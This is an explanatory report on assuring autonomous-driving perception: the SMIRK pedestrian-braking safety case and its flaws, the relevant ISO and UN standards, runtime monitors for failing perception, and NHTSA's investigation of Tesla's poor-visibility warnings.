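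Some jointly trained networks, such as Waymo's, still output objects and road features. Testers can score these outputs, but they must also check that the driving decision depends on them, because the network could detect a pedestrian correctly and still steer as if nobody were there.

It is unclear how far the experiments apply to the latest end-to-end systems. In both the small car and the Passat, the end-to-end network used a camera and the modular system used lidar or a similar depth sensor, so differences between the two systems may come from the sensors rather than the design. Both end-to-end networks were also small and trained on a single track or street. A network trained on driving data from a whole fleet might perform much better in an unfamiliar room or on simulated images.

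## A complete safety case for a pedestrian detector: SMIRK and the safety standards

A company that wants to deploy a perception network has to explain why its test results are good enough. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases for neural networks in cars were rarely public, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete example in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022).

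SMIRK brakes automatically for pedestrians and leaves the rest of the driving to a person. This is Level 1 on the SAE scale, where the car controls either steering or speed but not both. Swedish researchers and engineering companies built SMIRK for the driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC in a two-year project. RISE, the research institute that maintains the code, warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

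The developers kept the ODD as small as they could. SMIRK works on straight rural roads with clear lane markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* offers 104 more sequences with several pedestrians, but the safety case does not cover them.

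### How SMIRK decides to brake

When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network. At 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, so the network has to recognise people at almost 80 metres.

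The network is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used detector, with about 7.5 million weights. If it finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object looks like those in the training data. A few hand-written rules then exclude impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if confidence in the combined result is high enough, and it always brakes at full force.

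These checks reflect two hazards that the developers identified in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something else, which the developers call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. To cover both hazards, the top-level requirement is that SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

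### Six stages and 34 artefacts

Borg and colleagues organised the evidence using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages produce 34 artefacts, including documents, datasets, test results and the network. Each stage ends with an argument that links a claim to the evidence for it.

In the scoping stage, the developers describe the car, its ODD and its hazards, and assign part of the responsibility for safety to the network. In the requirements stage, they turn that responsibility into testable targets. SMIRK's network must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a time to collision under four seconds, and reject objects unlike its training data. Numerical limits on misses and false detections make the pedestrian requirement measurable.

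The data stage requires images that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The developers generated the images with scripts. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios, which vary the person's speed, direction and distance from the car. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which SMIRK should not brake.

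The safety case is complete only within narrow limits. The developers took the pedestrians in their ODD from the simulator's object catalogue, which has men and women in various clothes, a boy and a male construction worker, but no girls, female construction workers or wheelchair users. SMIRK's requirements also cover only upright pedestrians, so a person who has fallen on the road is outside the safety case.

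Borg and colleagues assigned different figures to each dataset:

| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is stricter than splitting the images at random, because the network has to find people it never saw in training.

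In the learning stage, the developers trained the network and chose a minimum confidence score of 0.448, which kept false detections within the limit on part of the development data. They then scored the network on the internal test data. The verification stage repeated the scoring on data that had not influenced development. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company, led this work and took no part in building the network. In the deployment stage, the developers put the network back into SMIRK and tested the whole system in the simulator.

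### Rejecting unfamiliar objects

The second network is an out-of-distribution detector, a simple runtime monitor for inputs unlike the training data. It is an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and rebuild it. SMIRK's version squeezes each image into 1,024 numbers. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy measures how unusual an image is:

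error = average of (original pixel value − rebuilt pixel value)²

SMIRK rejects an object if the error exceeds 0.004. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the copy is wrong by 0.05 at every pixel, the error is 0.0025 and SMIRK accepts the object, but at 0.08 the error is 0.0064 and SMIRK rejects it.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone in the road made too little difference to the total error. They got better results by cutting out the detected object and stretching it to the average proportions of a pedestrian.

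The autoencoder could not distinguish cylinders from people at close range, probably because few training images showed anyone so near. SMIRK therefore uses it only for objects at least ten metres away. Once SMIRK rejects an object, the rejection stands whatever later images show. This prevents SMIRK from reversing a correct rejection of a cone, but if it wrongly rejects a person even once, it will not brake automatically for that person, whose only protection is then the driver.

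On the internal test data, the out-of-distribution detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and rejected every shape, while adding only 20 misses in that range. On the verification data, it again rejected every shape and cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it added 2,762 misses. These figures don't show how the reduction in false detections would compare with the added misses on a road, because 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian, whereas most objects a real car encounters are not pedestrians.

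### From a braking hazard to a number

One requirement shows how the stages connect. The hazard is that SMIRK fails to brake for a pedestrian, so the network must identify pedestrians when a collision is less than four seconds away. The developers expressed part of this requirement as a limit that the network may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. They linked that limit to a requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the ODD.

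The verification data contain 92,592 images of objects within 50 metres. The pedestrian detector alone missed the person in 165 of them, or 0.18%. Adding the out-of-distribution detector raised the number of misses to 2,927, or 3.2%. This is less than half the limit, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met the requirement. That result supports the claim that the network meets its safety requirements, which supports the top claim, that the network fulfils its share of the system's safety requirements within the ODD.

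The results for each figure, at all distances, are less reassuring:

| Figure | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues treated the child as the most difficult case and checked its results separately. More than 90% of the misses for the child occurred beyond 80 metres, where the child fills only a few pixels and SMIRK's requirements no longer apply. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 0.81% of images.

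The paper gives no such check for the construction worker, but its counts allow one. All 2,762 misses that the out-of-distribution detector added were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the worker. Each figure appears in roughly 30,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in 8–9% of those images, which is over the 7% limit. The average does not show this because the detector rarely rejected the other two figures.

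The people in the development data probably wore casual or business clothes, so a man dressed for road work looked unfamiliar. If so, the out-of-distribution detector worked as designed, and the fault lies in treating an unfamiliar appearance as a reason not to brake. Construction workers also spend more time on roads than most people.

### Requirements that SMIRK missed or barely met

The verification results for the four main numerical requirements were:

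| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as checked | 0.13% | 2.3% |

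The first result is further from its limit than it looks, because Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by all the images, including those that show only a shape. SMIRK found the person in 98% of the images that contain a pedestrian.

On its own, the pedestrian detector exceeded the limit on false detections on both the internal test data and the verification data. Borg and colleagues took this as confirmation that SMIRK needed the out-of-distribution detector, which brought the system well within the limit. Most of the remaining false detections were of distant children whose predicted boxes overlapped the labels too little to count as correct. Borg and colleagues argue that braking in these cases is not ghost braking, because the car should brake for a child even if the box is inaccurate.

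The last requirement is the most troubling, because SMIRK failed it as written. At most 1% of runs of five consecutive images, which cover half a second, may contain two or more misses. SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, which passed only because the table of results in the paper applies a limit of 3%. The paper concludes that SMIRK met every requirement and does not mention the difference between the two limits, which may be a slip in one of the documents.

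SMIRK met its other targets comfortably. The largest error in a pedestrian's estimated position was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds to analyse, about half the 100 milliseconds available at ten images a second.

AMLAS also requires developers to keep a log of erroneous behaviour, and Borg and colleagues used it to record weaknesses they did not count as failures. The log includes the trouble with distant children and the autoencoder's poor performance at close range. It also lists partly visible pedestrians, such as someone entering the edge of the picture. SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 226 of 1,031 such images, or 22%. Although there were few of these images, the weakness is important because many pedestrians who step into the road enter the camera's view from the side.

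Tests of the whole system revealed other problems. The developers varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. This gave 2,430 combinations, from which they selected 25 that together include every possible pair of values. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these collisions, the person started only 15 metres away, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact.

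In the other collision, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16. Hard braking in the roughly one second before impact should have cut the car's speed by several metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked but barely slowed the car, and they don't explain why. Both tests counted as passes because the requirement is only to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

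The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 tests and in four more that randomly changed the numbers by up to 10%. SMIRK braked in all eight. This is consistent with the misses on single images, because if SMIRK failed to brake for the worker in 9% of tests, it would still brake in all eight almost half the time. Testing every pair of values can also miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. For example, none of the 25 tests had the worker crossing at a right angle at medium distance.

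The evidence that SMIRK avoids ghost braking is weaker still. SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes, but the simulator contains only scripted objects. The tests included no animals, although the developers name an animal on a collision course as an example of the hazard. They acknowledge that the result is limited because their negative examples lack variety. They also gave every shape the same simple radar signature, so a realistic object might produce a different radar response.

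### One hazard, three standards

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deal with different reasons why a car might fail to brake for a construction worker.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a damaged memory chip that corrupts the camera image or a programming error that loses the brake command. In their 2019 review, Borg and colleagues explain that engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well the driver can control it and how badly it could injure someone. These ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development and testing, and functions below A need only ordinary quality management.

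ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, the camera, computer and brakes may all work as designed, but the network fails to recognise the worker, or the out-of-distribution detector rejects him. Engineers identify what could trigger such a failure, change the design if the risk is too high, and test the hazardous situations they know about. They must then look for situations they did not foresee and estimate how likely the car is to meet one. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

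ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with the AI component itself. In this example, engineers would ask whether the requirements mentioned people in work clothes, whether the training data included enough of them and whether the tests reported results for them separately. The document covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but gives no detailed guidance for particular methods such as deep neural networks.

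SMIRK's developers combined AMLAS with ISO 21448, but they finished before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. Going by the scope of each document, their 34 artefacts would fit roughly as follows:

| AMLAS stage | Artefacts | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping (7) | System safety requirements, ODD, system description, network description, requirements assigned to the network, argument template, argument | ISO 21448; ISO/PAS 8800 for the network description and its assigned requirements |
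| Requirements (4) | Network requirements, results of their review, argument template, argument | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Data (9) | Data requirements, their justification, three datasets, generation log, validation results, argument template, argument | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Learning (5) | Development log, trained network, internal test results, argument template, argument | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Verification (4) | Test log, test results, argument template, argument | ISO/PAS 8800; ISO 21448 for known hazardous situations |
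| Deployment (5) | Test scenarios, system test results, log of erroneous behaviour, argument template, argument | ISO 21448 |

None of the artefacts belongs mainly to ISO 26262. RISE limits the safety case to problems that machine learning introduces and assumes that the surrounding development process complies with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. A car maker would have to demonstrate that compliance, including for the open-source libraries that SMIRK uses.

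SMIRK's testing also includes little of the search for unforeseen situations that ISO 21448 calls for. The tests follow a fixed grid of conditions and depart from it only by random changes of up to 10%. Borg and colleagues plan to add automated searches for dangerous scenarios, but in a simulator these can only combine things that somebody has already modelled.

The standards have changed since the developers began. ISO 21448 was still a candidate when they wrote their paper and became a full standard in 2022. The second edition of ISO 26262 extended its scope from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to produce and less formal than a full standard. ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026, so a company that follows the first edition may soon need to update its evidence.

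### Rules for cars without a driver

SMIRK can hand a difficult situation back to the driver, but a driverless car needs a safety argument that covers the whole driving task. UL 4600, an American standard for such vehicles, appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. It requires an independently assessed safety case and lists topics the case should cover, but it sets no pass/fail criteria for perception systems.

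The United Nations has since taken a similar approach. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order them to correct defects later.

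Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, which the NTSB found missing at Uber. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that they must show that their tests, including any simulations, are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, a benchmark that covers the whole driving task, not just what a person can see in a photograph. Manufacturers must also record safety data and monitor their cars after deployment.

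The rules contain few fixed tests. At a meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria, according to records collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A manufacturer therefore still has to choose and defend figures like SMIRK's 7%. Regulators can challenge those figures, and under the draft described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), they may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

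Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) put it before member countries in a notice dated 30 July, and they have six months to object. UN News had expected the new framework to take effect about a month after its adoption. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China is preparing its own regulation, based on the draft global text but with more detailed provisions. The US road-safety regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

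Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. In papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment method and that some assessments have no matching requirement. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. End-to-end systems pose the same difficulty for AMLAS, since SMIRK's requirements for finding pedestrians make sense only because its network reports the pedestrians it finds.

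### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

A safety case begins with the claim that the system is safe, and its writers then collect evidence to support it. Critics object that this encourages the writers to rationalise a decision the company has already made, such as a launch date. The writers may choose favourable tests, explain away bad results or set a limit after seeing what the system can achieve. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades.

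SMIRK had no launch date, yet its safety case shows how the problem can arise without bad intent. Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed in a feasibility study that it suited SMIRK. They used earlier research to set the limits on misses and false detections. None of these figures comes from an estimate of how many collisions would be acceptable. The safety case can therefore show that SMIRK met its targets, but not that a car meeting them would be safe.

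Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can catch weak arguments. SMIRK had more review than many research systems. Separate engineers tested the network, the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, and journal reviewers assessed the paper. But the engineers and inspectors all belonged to the project producing the safety case, and the published paper still contains the conflict between the 1% and 3% limits. An outside authority that can order its own tests, as under the UN rules, has less reason to accept the developer's view. It may still miss a problem if it examines only the evidence the developer selected.

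Another reply is to require developers to look for evidence against each claim and record what they find. The log of erroneous behaviour partly does this, but SMIRK's developers filled it with weaknesses they had noticed, and the construction worker is not among them. Under a stricter method, developers would state in advance what result would defeat a claim. For the limit on misses, that result could be SMIRK missing more than 7% of the images of any one figure within 50 metres. The verification team could have checked this with data it already had, and the claim would have failed.

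Safety cases also have the advantage of making problems easier to find. Borg and colleagues wrote down each requirement and published the counts behind each result, so a reader can find both problems without running SMIRK.

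## Tesla's poor-visibility warnings: testing the component that detects failing perception

Tesla has not published a safety case like SMIRK's for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its Level 2 system, which drives while a person supervises. Sun glare, fog or dust can obscure the view of the cameras FSD relies on. A separate component, the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. It is a runtime monitor, which checks perception during driving and warns or intervenes when it becomes unreliable. Most of the public evidence about Tesla's monitor comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which has been investigating the monitor since October 2024.

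### Nine crashes

Until mid-2021, Tesla's driving software used both cameras and radar. Tesla then began switching to cameras alone, a design it calls Tesla Vision. It developed the degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The main public record of what followed is a pair of summaries dated 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the investigation, and a document with the same title opened the second.

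NHTSA began the first stage, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes that Tesla had reported. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles. By the time NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, it covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles. One person had died and another had been injured. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

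In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions such as glare, or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the driver got no useful warning that perception had failed.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though the effect might only have been an earlier warning.

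The true number of crashes may well be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. For example, a search for crashes in fog finds only those that a person or a program has labelled as foggy, and a detector that failed to detect the fog cannot supply that label.

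Some reports also arrive late or not at all. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it was auditing the company's crash reporting because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. A letter from Senator Markey's office adds that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communication equipment. NHTSA is now analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

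Nine crashes can show that the detector failed in particular cases, but not how often it fails. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage under FSD and under manual driving, which would allow a crash rate to be calculated. Judging the change from radar to cameras would also require the distance driven in fog or glare by similar cars with and without radar.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

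Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that conflicting data from several sensors confuse the software, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. His argument is reported in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article that is a weak source because it is labelled as AI-generated. It also reports that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it because it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio.

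The argument has some force. Radar also picks up echoes from bridges and roadside signs, and a car that reacts to them may brake when nothing is in its way. NHTSA also spent four years investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas and closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Adding radar does not guarantee that a network will use it well. In tests of camera-radar fusion, radar could not compensate for disturbed images, and Zoox, whose robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, still had to issue a safety recall over smoke.

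A conflict between sensors can reveal that one of them is wrong. If the radar indicates a solid object 80 metres ahead but the camera shows an empty road, the car can slow down or warn the driver before determining which is wrong. A car with only cameras has to judge the quality of its images from the images alone. Having several cameras helps if one lens is dirty, but fog affects them all.

Tesla's technical answer is "direct photon counting", which it described on an earnings call in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare. The name suggests that the network receives the camera sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve contrast that processing would lose when the sun is low. It would help less in thick fog, which scatters the light from a stopped lorry before it reaches the lens. 试驾备忘录 also reports that version 15 of FSD,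 released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather. Adjusting speed is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the software recognises the bad weather.

### How runtime monitors work

Tesla has not published how its detector works, but researchers have published several such detectors for steering networks. SelfOracle, one of the best known, uses only the camera image. Like SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector, it raises an alarm when an autoencoder reconstructs the image badly. SelfOracle's autoencoder is trained on normal driving. The tester records the reconstruction errors during normal driving, fits a probability distribution to them and sets the alarm threshold at a value that, for example, only 1% of errors in normal driving should exceed.

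SelfOracle uses no information from the network that steers the car, so it cannot detect when that network handles a familiar image badly. ThirdEye is meant to correct this with attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the network's decision. On a clear road, the map may highlight the lane edges in frame after frame. If the highlights start jumping between the verge and the sky, the network may no longer be following the road. The best-performing version of ThirdEye scores how much the map changes over time.

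Uncertainty estimates are a more direct approach. In a deep ensemble, several networks learn the same task from different random starting points, and the monitor measures how much their answers differ:

uncertainty = (1/N) Σ (θₙ − θ̄)²

Here θₙ is the steering angle from network n, θ̄ is the average angle and N is the number of networks. Suppose five networks give angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees on a clear road. Their average is 2 degrees and the uncertainty is 0.004. In fog they give −4, 0, 2, 4 and 8 degrees. The average is still 2 degrees, so the car would steer as before, but the uncertainty has risen to 16. A variant called MC-Dropout takes less computation to train because it needs only one network. It runs the network several times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off.

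*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared these monitors on 265 failures in which a simulated car left the road. Some happened in darkness or bad weather, and others in sunshine because the steering network was badly trained. The table gives averages for alarms raised one, two and three seconds before the failure.

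| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were right | Failures predicted, badly trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 95% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 93% |

SelfOracle predicted 95% of failures in extreme weather but missed many that happened in sunshine, because the images looked normal. ThirdEye caught most of these but raised many false alarms. Its attention maps took about 105 times as long to compute as the output of an ensemble of five networks, which needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image. But these were small steering networks, and running five copies of a network trained on a whole fleet's data would take far more computation.

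The ensemble of 50 did less well in the test most relevant to Tesla. In moderate rain, fog and snow, it predicted every failure one or two seconds ahead but only 70% of them three seconds ahead. The table also somewhat overstates performance, because Grewal and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold using the same failures they evaluated it on. The ensembles also seem to have scored stored images from drives by other networks, so the study shows that they can recognise dangerous images but doesn't show whether they can recognise their own mistakes.

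### Newer tests of monitors

Tonella and Stocco helped develop both SelfOracle and ThirdEye, so their comparison is not an independent replication. Later work mostly reuses the ideas in harder settings. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) used SelfOracle in the CARLA simulator to find risky moments in drives that had ended safely, then altered the traffic around those moments to look for crashes. A method that forecast the movements of nearby road users exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle. A car about to cut in can look ordinary in a photograph, so how unusual an image looks is a poor sign of this kind of danger.

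*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) instead monitors the whole driving system, using messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules to estimate the risk of a collision in the next few seconds. It then improves by running new simulations chosen to resemble those it misclassified. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe frames, its detection rate for frames before a collision was 38 percentage points higher than the best earlier monitor's in one scenario and 30 points higher in another. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision in the first scenario and 2.8 seconds in the second. But at ten frames a second, a 5% rate averages 30 wrongly flagged frames a minute, so a car would have to wait for several flagged frames in a row before alerting anyone, which uses up some of the warning time.

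Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a monitor predicts failures better when it uses a driving network's internal signals. The monitors had to predict when the path planned by VAD, an end-to-end driving network, would be more than two metres off on average. Each was scored by the chance that it rates a random failure as riskier than a random success, where 0.5 is guessing. A monitor that used the internal signals scored 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal signals brought no clear improvement.

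The second monitor had an obvious advantage because the error is calculated from the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that can't be identified from the path alone, such as those that depend on how close the car comes to other road users, and again found no clear gain from internal signals. They also tested a network that maps lanes, and found that monitors trained to predict errors did better than those that only measured how unusual the internal signals were. Networks often, but not always, get unfamiliar scenes wrong.

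### Why most alarms can be false

A useful alarm for poor visibility is hard to build because poor visibility is rare in everyday driving. Suppose Tesla's customers drive for 100,000 minutes, and visibility is poor in 100 of them. Suppose also that a monitor detects 90% of the poor-visibility minutes (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest.

| | Degraded minutes | Clear minutes | Total |
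|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of time with degraded visibility. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and one correct alarm every two or three weeks. Many drivers would probably learn to ignore them.

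Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor miss more degraded minutes. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and sensitivity to 60%, about 37% of alarms are right, but the driver gets no warning in 40 of the degraded minutes instead of 10. For half of the alarms to be right at 90% sensitivity, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

A company can also keep the alarms and make them less annoying. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Without the chime, a driver who has looked away from the screen can miss the alert. Tesla's reasons for the change are not public, so it is unclear whether false alarms were among them.

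Sensitivity also says nothing about whether a warning comes in time. Suppose a car travels at 110 km/h (30.6 m/s) towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alarm and then brakes at 7 m/s². The distance needed to stop is

30.6 × 1.5 + 30.6² / (2 × 7) ≈ 46 + 67 = 113 metres

which the car would otherwise cover in 3.7 seconds. An alarm two seconds before the impact would count as a success in most of the studies above, but this driver would still crash. At 48 km/h, the speed in Grewal and colleagues' simulations, the same driver needs about 2.5 seconds.

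### What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 requests, several of which together cover the evidence needed to judge a runtime monitor.

| Evidence requested | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Size of the training, validation and test data, with the number of fog, glare and dust examples | Whether the detector could learn each condition, and whether the tests could measure it |
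| True and false positives, true and false negatives | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate |
| Alarm thresholds, with dates and reasons for any changes | How Tesla balanced missed conditions against false alarms |
| Ten random examples of each condition that triggers the detector | Whether the labels make sense to a person |
| Time from the first obstruction of the view to its recognition, the alert and disengagement | Whether the driver has time to respond |
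| Greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much perception itself deteriorates |

The first four rows apply separately to "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", apparently the older and newer versions of the detector. NHTSA counts visibility as reduced only when the car cannot correct the problem itself, so the definition excludes rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can handle.

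The number of examples for each condition matters because even a large test set may contain few dusty scenes. If it has 50 and the detector recognises 45 of them, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 78% and 97%.

NHTSA was also right to ask for all four counts instead of a percentage. If the monitor from the alarm example were tested on 5,000 degraded and 5,000 clear minutes, it would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. On the road, where degraded minutes are rare, only 8% would be. With the four counts, NHTSA can calculate the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate and apply them to a realistic mix of driving. False negatives are the hardest to count, because someone has to find the degraded scenes the detector missed, and Tesla has already described problems with its labels.

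Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and NHTSA has asked what the company means by the term, how it calculates the figure and whether the definition has changed. The definition can greatly affect the count. Suppose the old detector recognises glare in 900 of 1,000 recordings, and an update fixes 60 of the failures but misses glare in 40 recordings that the old version handled. Counting each newly failed recording gives 40 regressions, while counting only a fall in the total gives none, because the total rises to 920. NHTSA has also asked for any comparisons between versions and any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change to cameras alone.

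NHTSA also requires Tesla to list any changes in updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Tesla must state whether these changes caused the system to miss more real hazards.

NHTSA's request about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" drew the most press attention. Tesla had submitted the document earlier, and NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The agency has asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the contents are not public, and the title alone doesn't show how well the system performs with or without radar.

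The letter also quotes 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this claim has less reason to take over when the monitor triggers a warning.

### Tesla's response

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", regressions and the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. The detector's dataset sizes and error counts were still due on 12 August.

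Both dates have passed, but Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. As of 5 December 2026, 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as open, and no safety recall or decision to close the case had emerged.

The answers may never become public in full. Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The company also requested confidentiality for data on 22 crash reports (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight crash reports (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). In the 2026 request, Tesla argued that disclosure would help competitors by revealing how its software works and how it investigates incidents.

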